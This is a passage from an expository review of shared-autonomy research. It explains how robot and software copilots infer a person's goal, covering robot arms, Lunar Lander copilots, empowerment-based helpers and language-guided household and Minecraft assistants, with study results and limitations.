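When the prediction was right, every participant was faster on hard reaches with aggressive help than with timid help, while easy reaches took about the same time with either. When the prediction was wrong, timid help was faster for both. Across all trials, people took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help.

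That average makes aggressive help look worse than it might be in practice, because the researchers set the program to be wrong half the time. They estimate that aggressive help would save time overall if the program were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. By Horvitz's threshold, a wrong takeover therefore loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. The estimate is rough, since it comes from eight people and from mistakes they could still reverse. It doesn't account for takeovers that do more harm than a delay, such as knocking over a glass.

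People mostly preferred the faster help. But when the reach was easy and the prediction was correct, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive program's movements without realising that they were not in control.

The researchers then used the recorded movements to compare two methods of predicting which object a person wanted. The method that used the path of the movement was right much more of the time than the one that chose the nearest object. The test was unfair to the second method because the target was always the farther object, but the path still gave better predictions after the researchers allowed for this. Both methods did worse when the help was aggressive, because people moved less precisely and their movements became weaker evidence of their goal.

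### Recognising that the goal is not on the list

In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, a person could correct the program by moving closer to the right object, but this doesn't work if the program has no record of the object.

Suppose a program knows about a cup and a bottle, but the person is reaching for a spoon. The person's path has a probability of only one in 1,000 if the goal is the cup and one in 100,000 if it is the bottle. Bayes' rule compares only the known objects, so with equal priors the cup gets a posterior of 99%. A program that uses the posterior as its confidence will pull the arm hard toward the cup.

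Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, base the program's confidence on how well the best known goal explains the path. They do this with the noise parameter β. Most programs fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it separately for each goal. In their version a higher β means fewer errors, and the estimate is roughly

β = tk / (2 × excess cost)

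where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions the person controls, and the excess cost is the detour from the earlier formula. (The full version adds a constant to the excess cost, which keeps β from becoming too large.) The person's share of control is 1/β, or all of it when β is below 1.

Suppose someone has steered in two dimensions for 10 steps. If the excess cost for the cup is 2, β is 5, so the person has 20% of the control and the program has 80%. If the excess cost is 20 for the cup and higher for every other goal, β is at most 0.5 and the program leaves the person in full control. It can then prompt the person to demonstrate the new task, infer the goal from the demonstrations, and add it to its list.

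Eleven people tested the method by steering a simulated arm from a keyboard. When the goal was on the program's list, the method did about as well as blending and better than no help. The researchers then tried two tasks that were not on the list, reaching a new place and pouring from a cup. People made fewer errors and pressed fewer keys with the method than with blending, which pulled them toward a known goal and sometimes kept them from pouring. On these tasks the method did about as well as no help, which is the best it could do by not intervening.

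After five demonstrations of each task, people needed fewer key presses than without help. The learned assistance did not make them more accurate at reaching the unlisted place, which was easy to reach anyway.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot easily distinguish an unknown goal from a very unsteady hand. In the example above, an excess cost of 20 might mean that the person wants the spoon, or that they want the cup and have a severe tremor. In the second case, the program would stop helping someone who badly needs it. Measuring each person's usual unsteadiness beforehand, as Gopinath and colleagues did for breath commands, might reduce the problem. Most of Zurek and colleagues' participants had a technical background, and the paper does not mention any with a motor impairment.

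### Steering a person toward a different goal

The methods described so far treat the person's goal as correct, but sometimes the robot has information that the person lacks, such as that the bottle they chose is too heavy for the arm. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues designed a program that tries to lead the person to a better choice but gives way if they resist.

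The program estimates the person's goal and their adaptability, meaning the probability that they will switch to the goal the robot seems to be heading for. The robot starts toward the better bottle. If the person starts pushing the same way, the program raises its estimate of their adaptability and the robot continues. If they keep pushing toward their original choice, the program lowers the estimate and the robot follows them.

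How long the program persists depends on the rewards the researchers assign. In their experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement deducted up to 0.32 points. Four such steps could therefore outweigh the better bottle's one-point advantage.

In the experiment, 51 participants used a joystick-controlled arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each chose a bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then set the program to treat the other as better. One group used the adaptive program, another used a program that always followed the person, and the third used one that always went to the "better" bottle.

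Nine of the 16 people with the adaptive program went along with the robot's choice on the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed them changed their goal. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them. They did not trust it significantly less than the one that always followed them, although the groups may have been too small to detect a real difference.

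These results show that a robot's movements can change what a person tries to do. They are weaker evidence that people will accept being redirected in daily life, because the participants had little reason to care which bottle came first. The researchers had also warned the adaptive group that the robot might not follow their commands. Someone who wants a particular drink would probably resist for longer, and may be right to, because the program's choice is only assumed to be better.

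### How people adapt to assistance

Goal inference usually assumes that people steer an assisted arm as they would an unassisted one. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this assumption.

In the first study, 24 people played a computer game in which they moved a fast spiked ball to pop bubbles. They played once with direct control, once sharing control equally with a program, and once with the program moving the ball by itself and using their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. They popped more bubbles as the program's share of control increased, but they also changed how they played.

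When control was split equally between person and program, many people aimed at a group of bubbles and let the program make the fine movements. When the program had full control, 10 of the 24 people described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight said they pressed very little. The recordings matched these accounts, with people changing direction less as the program did more. A program that treats a held-down key as a careful choice of bubble will be wrong about what the person meant.

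For the second experiment, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance system had no information about the cups. It inferred which of three empty points around the cups the person wanted, and pulled the arm toward those points.

When 30 people shared control equally with the robot arm, they grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts, and 23 of them succeeded at least once. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to each person's performance. The 16 people who had done worst got 80% of the control and a slower arm, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The nine who had succeeded exactly twice kept the same settings and succeeded in 16 of 36. The five best got only 20% of the control and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20.

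The five best performers had only 20% of the control, so they could not have stopped a full-strength pull by pushing straight against it. They must have found places where the pulls balanced, or pushed in ways that changed the program's inference. Several participants described looking for a position above a cup where the arm would stay steady, and one described first moving the joystick around to learn how the arm responded.

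Success alone is weaker evidence of a strategy, since anyone who sees an arm drifting can push it back. The researchers did not test the same task without the false assistance, so it is unclear how much harder the pull made the task. People improved slightly with practice, but this may partly have come from getting used to the joystick. The bubble game is better evidence of a strategy, because the same people changed their input when the assistance changed.

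The experiments suggest that people treat assistance as part of the machine they are learning to operate. This can help them overcome a wrong inference, but it also makes their commands harder to interpret. For example, a small exploratory push may have no goal behind it. A person who has learned to let hindsight optimization control most of the arm's movement also gives it fewer commands from which to infer a goal.

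### Finding the goals with a camera

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of goals by training a copilot through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, or by having the robot look for possible goals. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes VOSA, a system that uses a camera on the wrist of a robot arm. An object detector counts the objects in view, and the system uses this count and the camera's depth measurements to locate each one. It then applies policy blending, updating the list of objects as the scene changes.

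VOSA bases its confidence mostly on distance and partly on whether the person is pushing toward the object. It never takes more than 80% of the control, so the person can always oppose it.

Eighteen people used VOSA, direct control, and a blending program that received its list of objects in advance. When they moved two objects to new places, they were faster with VOSA than with direct control, but about 8 seconds slower than with the blending program, which had the exact position of every object.

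In another task, the object participants wanted stood behind and between two others, and the advance list contained only the front two. The blending program did worse than no help, and participants rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for direct control and 2.1 for VOSA. The program kept pulling the arm from one wrong object to the other, and one participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Nobody preferred the program with the incomplete list. Most preferred VOSA, but more than a third preferred direct control.

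The researchers designed this task to make the program with the missing object fail, so it shows how bad such a failure can be but not how common it is. In a third task, a second person kept adding bottles for the participant to put on a shelf, and VOSA was not significantly faster than the other program. The researchers also helped VOSA by supplying the places where objects should go. Three people preferred direct control in all three tasks, even when the assistance worked well.

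A robot cannot infer what a person wants to do with objects just from knowing where they are. A jar of pasta may be closer to a laptop than to a cooking pot, but someone moving the jar probably wants to pour it into the pot. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and uses a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, to supply such common knowledge.

While the person steers, Casper uses the model to list plausible actions for the objects in view, such as picking up the jar or pouring from it. It then calls the model several separate times to pick the most likely action based on the recent camera images and movements. If enough of the answers agree, Casper suggests the action aloud, and the person presses a key to accept or reject it. If they accept, the robot carries out the action by itself and then returns control. If too few agree, Casper makes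 no suggestion and the person continues to steer.

Thirteen people used Casper on a mobile robot for tasks with two to five steps. The researchers compared it with direct control and two older inference methods, one based on the nearest object and the other on Bayes' rule.

| Task | Direct control | Nearest object | Bayes' rule | Casper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 75% | 8% | 44% | 83% |
| Toys | 79% | 38% | 33% | 91% |
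| Door | 75% | 75% | 57% | 91% |

The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded within a time limit. Casper also reduced the average time from 256 seconds with direct control to about 219. The two older methods were often worse than no help, even though the researchers had Casper choose the type of action for them, so they had to choose only the object. But the tasks involved many choices that depended on context, and the older methods would probably do better when someone wants to pick up the nearest cup.

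Casper's agreement check is a version of Horvitz's threshold for asking. In separate tests on recorded movements, Casper made more false predictions when Liu and colleagues removed the check. But repeated calls to one model can all produce the same mistake, so the level of agreement is not the probability that a prediction is right. The person can reject a wrong suggestion, but each one interrupts them.

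Asking first prevents the struggle for control that people had with the incomplete list, but the person gives up steering during the action, when the feeding study suggests small corrections can help. Casper's participants were all able-bodied and used a SpaceMouse, a controller that can move an arm in six dimensions at once. People limited to a two-axis joystick would have more to gain from the help, but their movements would give the model less information.

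## Copilots for pilots who misjudge the controls

Casper chooses from a list of plausible actions, but a program helping a pilot who could land anywhere has no such list. Researchers often study this problem with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. The pilot can see the flags, but the researchers hide their position from the copilot, so it can infer the landing site only from the pilot's actions.

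### Learning which commands are good enough

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot by trial and error. The copilot receives the craft's position, motion and tilt, along with the pilot's current command. A neural network then estimates the total reward to expect after taking each of six possible actions.

Part of the copilot's reward is a fixed penalty for speed and tilt. At the end of each attempt, it also receives a large bonus for landing at the right site or a large penalty for crashing. The copilot can't observe the site, so it earns the bonus more often if it learns how the pilot's commands relate to the site's location. It doesn't need a list of goals, a model of the pilot or a description of the game's physics.

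A copilot that always took the highest-valued action would stop pilots from seeing what their own commands do and adjusting them. Reddy and colleagues' copilot instead discards the poor actions and executes whichever remaining one is closest to the pilot's command. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − t) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

where Q is the estimated value and t is the tolerance, from 0 to 1. At 0 the copilot always takes the best action, and at 1 it accepts any command.

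Suppose the actions range in value from −40 to 60 and t is 0.6, so an action needs a value of at least 0 to be acceptable. The pilot steers left with the main engine off, which is worth −10. All the acceptable actions have the engine on, and steering left with the engine on is worth 20. The copilot therefore keeps the pilot's steering and fires the engine, although steering right with the engine on would have been worth 60.

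Unlike Horvitz's threshold, this rule does not depend on how much is at stake. The copilot would reject an action worth 59.1 even if the six actions ranged in value only from 59 to 60.

### Pilot, copilot and both together

The first experiments used simulated pilots. One usually repeated its last action, like a person with slow reactions, and another took a random action 30% of the time.

| Who was flying | Landed at the site | Crashed |
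|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Slow pilot alone | 15% | 75% |
| Slow pilot with copilot | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Erratic pilot alone | 15% | 70% |
| Erratic pilot with copilot | 24% | 16% |
| Skilled simulated pilot alone | 72% | 3% |

The copilot could stay in the air but had no way of finding the landing site, while the pilots knew where the site was but kept crashing. Together they did better than either alone, though far worse than a skilled pilot. When the researchers gave the copilot the set of possible sites and a roughly correct model of the slow pilot, Bayesian goal inference worked better than learning from raw commands, so a list of goals is still worth using when someone can write one.

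Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, on a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with help. With help, they also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often than it did. The tolerance dropped to 0 whenever the player pressed no key, so some of the help consisted of the copilot taking full control. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

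In one test, four people had to land a real drone on a small pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. They saw only the camera's view, which made the pad hard to find. According to Reddy and colleagues' project page, the copilot had the pad's location but not the pilot's choice of object. The pilot and copilot together succeeded more often than either did alone.

The drone test shows that a person and a copilot can divide a task, but it provides little evidence about the tolerance rule. The researchers set the tolerance to 1 while the person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise, so the two simply took turns. People typically turned the camera toward the object first and then let the copilot fly to the pad. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

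A copilot may also improve assisted flying without making the pilot any better at flying alone. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested this on Lunar Lander with simulated students. Its method, designed to build skill as well as prevent crashes, left them better at landing unaided than the 2018 copilot did. Results from simulated students do not show whether people would benefit in the same way.

### A sensible pilot with the wrong picture of the craft

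The 2018 copilot learns to compensate for bad commands without modeling why the pilot gives them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the same three researchers tried to explain such commands as the result of the pilot's false beliefs.

Their method first watches a person attempt tasks whose goals it has been given. It searches for a set of physical rules under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available, still allowing for some noise. Those rules are its estimate of what the person believes. After that it no longer needs to be told the goal. For each command, it works out what the person expected to happen next, then chooses the action a that comes closest to producing it:

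a = the action that minimises D(believed result of the person's command ‖ real result of a)

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Suppose a craft is drifting right at 3 metres per second. The pilot presses a key that she thinks will make it move left at 1 metre per second. The key actually gives a small push, which would leave the craft drifting right at 2 metres per second. The program infers that she wants to move left at 1 metre per second and fires the thruster to bring the craft as close to that velocity as it can.

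A simulated user believed that inertia didn't exist, and so kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The method correctly inferred this belief from the failed attempts, and with its help the user moved almost straight to the target.

Watching a person do one task is not enough to identify what they believe about the controls. If they only ever fly to one target, a belief that every key leads straight there would explain anything they do. The researchers therefore used several targets. In another simulation, on a grid, they scrambled the user's keys. The method learned the scrambling much more easily when it was the same everywhere than when it changed from square to square.

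### When noise and false belief call for different help

Suppose someone on that grid wants to go down but thinks the "left" key does it. A program that treats errors as random noise might put the chance of pressing "left" at 85% when the goal is on the left and 5% when it is below. Each press then favours the wrong goal by 17 to 1, and three presses together favour it by nearly 5,000 to 1. A program that correctly estimates what the person believes about the keys moves them down at the first press.

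For slips, a program that treats errors as random noise has the advantage. If a person understands the keys but hits the wrong one, this program can discount the press because it doesn't fit the others, while a program that translates commands will produce the effect of the wrong key. When the person understands the controls and doesn't slip, the two programs give the same help because neither has anything to fix.

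People's beliefs also change. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* assumes a fixed belief, which the researchers consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls unintuitive. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) instead models a person whose beliefs about the robot, such as how much inertia it has, become more accurate with experience. If the pilot in the earlier example learns about inertia and starts braking early, a program that still assumes her old belief will misread the braking and introduce an error.

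In the 12-person study, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often when their commands were translated. When asked whether their intended actions were carried out, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with translation and 2.75 without it. With translation, they changed commands 84 times a minute instead of 18, which helped them steady the craft.

The method inferred mainly that players believed the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits players who underestimate gravity, but it also fits players who understand the physics and react too slowly. The researchers compared the method only with unassisted play, so a copilot that simply damped the craft's movement might have helped as much. The study is good evidence that the translation helps, but weaker evidence that the method found what players believed.

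### Moving a command toward what experts do

Later copilots often learn from recordings of skilled flying, without rewards or a model of the user. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, on recordings with the goals removed. The model learns to turn random noise into actions that an expert might take in the craft's current situation.

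The copilot corrects a command by adding noise to it and then removing the noise step by step, which moves the command toward expert actions. The correction is stronger when the copilot uses a larger share of the full noising process. If the full process has 50 steps, a share of 0.4 means 20 steps of adding noise and 20 of removing it. A share of 0 leaves the command unchanged, and a share of 1 replaces it entirely. In a task with two possible goals, simulated pilots who wanted the left one usually reached it at moderate settings. At the highest setting, the copilot sent them left and right equally often.

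Seventeen people each played Lunar Lander 10 times with this copilot and 10 times without it. They landed successfully in 3 of 170 games (1.8%) without the copilot and 55 of 170 (32.4%) with it. However, two simulated pilots with no information about the landing site, one doing nothing and one acting at random, landed 27% and 25% of the time with the copilot, so much of the gain may have come from the copilot's own flying. People's commands probably mattered more in a variant where they flew to a point in the air. Their success rate rose from 17% to 35%, compared with 20–22% for the simulated pilots.

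*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaced diffusion's repeated steps with a consistency model, which jumps to a nearby expert action in one step. This took about 1 to 2 milliseconds in Lunar Lander, compared with 10 to 19 for diffusion. An erratic simulated pilot landed 26% of the time without help, 56% with diffusion and 85% with the consistency model. Diffusion was better for a simulated pilot whose commands were too weak, at 93% against 80%. When 10 people used a robot arm to insert pegs, their success rate rose from 67% to 83%, a useful gain, though the sample was small.

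Other copilots are designed to change the pilot's commands as little as possible. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) adds the smallest correction that meets general requirements such as not crashing. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a copilot that also adds corrections, and people completed three delicate assembly tasks faster and more often than with direct control. In one task, the copilot held the gripper above a peg and left the person to decide when to grasp it.

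*Shared Autonomy with IDA*, published in 2024, lets a diffusion copilot intervene only to keep the pilot out of states that are bad for every goal. Lunar Lander players preferred this copilot to both flying alone and ordinary shared control, and felt they had more autonomy.

### Keeping the person's options open

A helper can also work without knowing the person's goal or having expert recordings, by trying to increase what the person is able to do. *AvE* (2020) measures this as empowerment, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states a person can reach. If someone in a closed room can reach 4 places and opening the door raises that to 16, their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4. The helper opens the door without predicting where they will go. *AvE* reports success with real users, but a helper that had been told the goal did at least as well.

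Empowerment is hard to calculate when there are many possible states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates it with a neural network. The paper warns that a helper maximising empowerment may work against a person whose goal reduces their later options. For example, a copilot with no other aim might try to keep the pilot from landing, since a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

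*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant, training it to complete code only as far as it could confidently predict what the user would type. The assistant therefore stops before the user's next decision and leaves it open. In a double-blind study, 18 people preferred it to an ordinary assistant, although it made about 208 suggestions per user instead of 333.

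*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that giving a user more options can take power from a bystander. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring each person's power by the range of goals they could achieve, then combining these measures across everyone affected.

### A pilot who wants something experts never do

Suppose a pilot wants to fly fast and tilted over the flags, perhaps to film them, and doesn't intend to land. The copilots' designs suggest that each would respond differently, but the table shows predictions, not test results.

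| Copilot | Likely response to the tilted pass |
|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues' learned values | Blocks commands it scores badly for speed and tilt, unless the pilot's feedback has taught it otherwise |
| Inference of the pilot's belief | Carries out the pass, if it has the belief right |
| Diffusion or consistency model trained on landings | Pulls the craft toward a normal landing |
| *Shared Autonomy with IDA* | Allows the pass until the craft nears a state that is bad for every goal |
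| Empowerment | Allows the pass while the pilot keeps enough control to do other things |

The expert-based copilots have the most trouble telling deliberate but unusual movements from mistakes, because both differ greatly from the recordings. Yoneda and colleagues state that their method assumes the pilot's intention appears among the demonstrations. They also trained a separate model for each task, so a copilot trained on landings never had to help someone fly elsewhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training on very consistent experts may lead their copilot to reject safe but unconventional movements. More varied recordings would allow more of these movements but make real errors harder to recognise.

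*Robot Trajectron V3* (2026), which helps people steer a robot arm, learns from a program that plans arm movements. It sometimes pulls toward the wrong grasp when a person steers differently from the planner. One remedy the paper suggests is to check whether the person's commands agree with the inferred intention and adjust the help accordingly.

General safety requirements are less likely to interfere with unusual goals. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* trained its copilots without any task objective and used the same requirements whether pilots were landing or flying to a point in the air. But a requirement can also contain an assumption about goals. A penalty for tilt, for example, is neutral only if the pilot doesn't want to tilt.

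Inferring the pilot's belief avoids this problem during flight, because the program does not favour any goal. It returns in training, where the program assumes it has the right goal. If the pilot was practising tilted passes while the program assumed she was trying to land, it would attribute her flying to a false belief about the controls and then change commands she had understood correctly.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also warns that copilots trained on expert actions may struggle with unfamiliar tasks. Its method returns to inferring goals, but considers several possible goals and revises them as the person steers. To help with an unusual goal, it must still have that goal among the possibilities.

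## Helping someone who plans badly or gives incomplete instructions

The Lunar Lander copilots correct one command at a time. But a person can carry out every step as intended and still fail because the plan was bad. To help, a program has to infer the person's goal from a plan that could not achieve it.

In a maze puzzle that Alanqary and colleagues showed to onlookers, a player who wants the red gem uses a key too early and can never reach that gem. The noisily rational model then wrongly raises the probability that the player wants the yellow gem.

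### Why a wasted key misleads the simple model

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a helper thinks there is an 80% chance the player wants the red gem and a 20% chance they want the yellow one. The player can open the first door or turn back.

A player who wants the red gem can reach it in 20 steps by turning back for the other keys. Opening the door loses that gem, which the model scores as badly as a 60-step walk. A player who wants the yellow gem wastes only two steps by opening the door. With β at 8, the value that best matched the onlookers' answers in the experiment, the noisily rational model predicts a 0.7% chance that a player who wants red will open the door, and a 44% chance for a player who wants yellow.

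The richer model assumes that players search only a limited distance ahead, guided by how far away the gem would be if there were no doors. Suppose a player who wants the red gem fails to look as far as the second door 60% of the time, and opens the first door in 90% of those cases, giving a 54% chance of opening it. A player who wants the yellow gem has little reason to go that way, so suppose their chance is 5%.

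| Model of the player | Opens the door if they want red | Opens the door if they want yellow | Probability of red afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 0.7% | 44% | 6% |
| Limited planning | 54% | 5% | 98% |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the richer model with a program that keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each move, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. The program extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, so it doesn't have to work out a full plan for every goal in advance.

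A helper using the richer model would recognise the goal when the door opened, but by then the key would be gone. It might still fetch the missing keys, but to save the first key it would have to predict the mistake by working out where a short-sighted plan for each likely goal would lead. Neither paper tests a helper that does this.

### Mistakes in goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues' full model allows for confused goals, such as "paer" for "pear", as well as short-sighted plans and mistaken actions, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. On the spelling task, its correlation with people's judgements was 0.86.

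The simpler, noisily rational model did surprisingly well on one part of the spelling task. When a player's bad plan required going back only one or two moves, the model could treat the detour as a slip and still infer the right goal. The richer model is therefore most useful when a bad plan has lasting consequences or the player is confused about the goal itself.

People did not need to identify a mistake to infer the goal. When asked whether a mistake had occurred, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those in the spelling task. When a mistake in the spelling task was a mistaken action, they correctly identified it as that kind only 20% of the time. A helper might likewise infer the right goal without knowing what kind of mistake was made, but it may still need to know the kind to choose the right help. For example, someone who dropped a block needs it back, while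 someone with the wrong spelling in mind needs to be told that it is wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their model on the moves of five real people. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% in the spelling task, which had five. This is useful evidence that the model can infer real players' goals, but the sample was very small and the program only watched the players.

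### Combining what people do with what they say

Someone who wants help can also ask for it, but requests are often incomplete. CLIPS, the helper in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, infers the goal from actions and words together. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, acts on their own part of it, and mentions some of its steps aloud. For each possible goal g, it calculates

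P(g | actions, words) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | plan for g) × P(words | plan for g)

To calculate the last term, CLIPS identifies the commands that could summarise part of the plan. For each command, a language model estimates how likely a person giving it would be to use the user's words.

CLIPS can interpret incomplete instructions because it models people as mentioning only part of what they plan. In one version of the gem puzzle, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. The request fits a plan that needs both keys, so CLIPS fetches both.

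CLIPS doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, so it can stand still for a while without inferring that the goal requires no help.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the likely goals, as Javdani and colleagues' robot arm does. If a player asks the assistant to unlock "the red door" and there are two red doors, it picks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, so it doesn't have to determine which gem the player wants.

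### Three plates and a request for cutlery

In a simulated home, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person hasn't said how many. CLIPS considers 12 possible goals: setting one to four places, each with only a plate, a plate and cutlery, or a plate, cutlery and a bowl.

The third plate makes it unlikely that the person is setting only one or two places, and the request makes it unlikely that they want only plates. That leaves three or four places, with or without bowls. Someone setting four places would still need another plate and might have mentioned it, so suppose CLIPS assigns a 20% probability to four places.

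Three forks and three knives are useful for all the remaining goals. Suppose fetching a fourth set saves two steps if the person wants four places and wastes two steps if they don't. Fetching it would then waste 1.2 steps on average, so CLIPS should stop at three of each.

The helper needs the person's words to know that they want cutlery, and their actions to know how much to fetch. The researchers compared CLIPS with helpers that used only actions, helpers that used only words, and helpers that interpreted the request literally. The plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means that the plan to reach the goal was 26% longer.

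| Method | Probability given to the right goal, gem puzzle | Plan length, gem puzzle | Probability given to the right goal, home | Plan length, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | 1.54 to 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Human onlookers | 0.67 | – | – | – |

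In the gem puzzle, 97% of the keys and doors CLIPS chose were right, compared with 83% of those chosen by the 100 human onlookers. The poor result for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, is weak evidence about newer models. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) gave language models a similar puzzle and found that GPT-4o with worked examples and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as human participants.

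These results show that combining actions and words works well when people behave roughly as CLIPS's model of them predicts. The researchers wrote the 55 test problems themselves. CLIPS helped a simulated person who followed a sensible joint plan, while the human participants only watched and judged.

CLIPS also models the person as noisily rational, although three of its four authors had helped develop the limited-planning model. It can adjust its estimate of how erratic the person is, but that doesn't explain why someone would waste a key they needed. So in the wasted-key case, it could make the same error as the simple model unless the player's words clearly indicated the red gem.

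CLIPS can't ask a question when it is unsure. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that instead chooses moves so that the person's next action will reveal more about their goal. The method does not yet handle people who change their goal, and the researchers have not yet tested what happens when the robot misperceives a person's action.

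### A helper for building houses

CLIPS calculates a probability for every possible goal, which is practical for the 4 to 12 goals in its tests. But someone building a house in the video game Minecraft could want any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a helper for this task.

They treat it as an assistance game, in which the person and the helper share a score but only the person knows what earns points. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so wrongly loses one. A block considered alone is therefore worth placing, by Horvitz's threshold, if the helper is more than 50% sure it belongs there.

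A standard trial-and-error method failed because most of the helper's early guesses lost points, so the helper learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, and the network learns from the moves the search favours.

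The helper needed far more practice than real people could give it, so Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a builder. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine of which included help from an experienced player, and compared eight simulated builders with the recordings.

Two of the simulated builders learned only to earn points, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Both predicted real people's actions poorly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Helpers trained with them performed worst. The best helpers were trained with simulated builders that imitated the recordings but also planned ahead. The builder of this kind that the researchers chose finished 26% of a house in that time.

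This is further evidence against assuming that people are noisily rational, and here the assumption affected the quality of the help. But the point-seeking builders were so fast that their noise may have been too low. The comparison doesn't show how well a slower, noisier version would have worked.

With the chosen simulated builder, the helper built about 26% of each house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. A helper trained by imitation, similar to the early stages of chatbot training, built only 3%.

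### What happens when the person corrects the helper

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the AssistanceZero helper, once with the imitation-trained helper and once with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero helper than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained helper and 4.0 for the expert.

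Participants were impressed by how the helper responded to corrections. In one example, the helper builds the walls too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the helper removes the others. The network receives a record of which player last changed each block, and it learned in training to infer the goal from these changes, so nobody had to program this response.

One correction can save the person many repairs, which lowers the harm from a wrong guess. But because a single action has so much influence, the helper might take down part of a correctly built wall if someone broke a block by accident. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report what happened after accidental changes. Participants could display the finished house as a transparent blueprint while they built, so they had little chance to forget or confuse the goal.

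### Helpers for household tasks

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to infer a person's goal without recordings labelled with the real goal. As someone works in a simulated home, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. Training rewards the model more when those goals make the person's actions likely.

That reward has a loophole, because a goal involving every object in the house would explain almost any action. The researchers therefore use another language model to penalize implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. They also reward the model for spreading its probability over several goals, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

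In simulation, the best version made tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 17.0% without the check for plausible goals, to 10.3% when the model kept only one goal, and to 5.2% without the reward for spreading probability. Keeping several goals therefore mattered much more than ruling out implausible ones.

A helper that keeps changing its guess is also unhelpful. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and never picked anything up.

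Twelve people then completed four household tasks in the simulated home. MindZero made them 19.7% faster than they were alone, while the same language model without the training made them only 2.6% faster. Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from MindZero. The training helped a small model, but the study was too small to show whether MindZero matches the larger Gemini-3-Flash.

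MindZero updates the probabilities of a person's possible goals after each action. If someone picks up a second plate, for example, it becomes more likely that they are setting a table for two. In the household tests, a language model estimated how likely each action was for a given goal, so MindZero's tolerance of mistakes depends on whether that model rates them as plausible. Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

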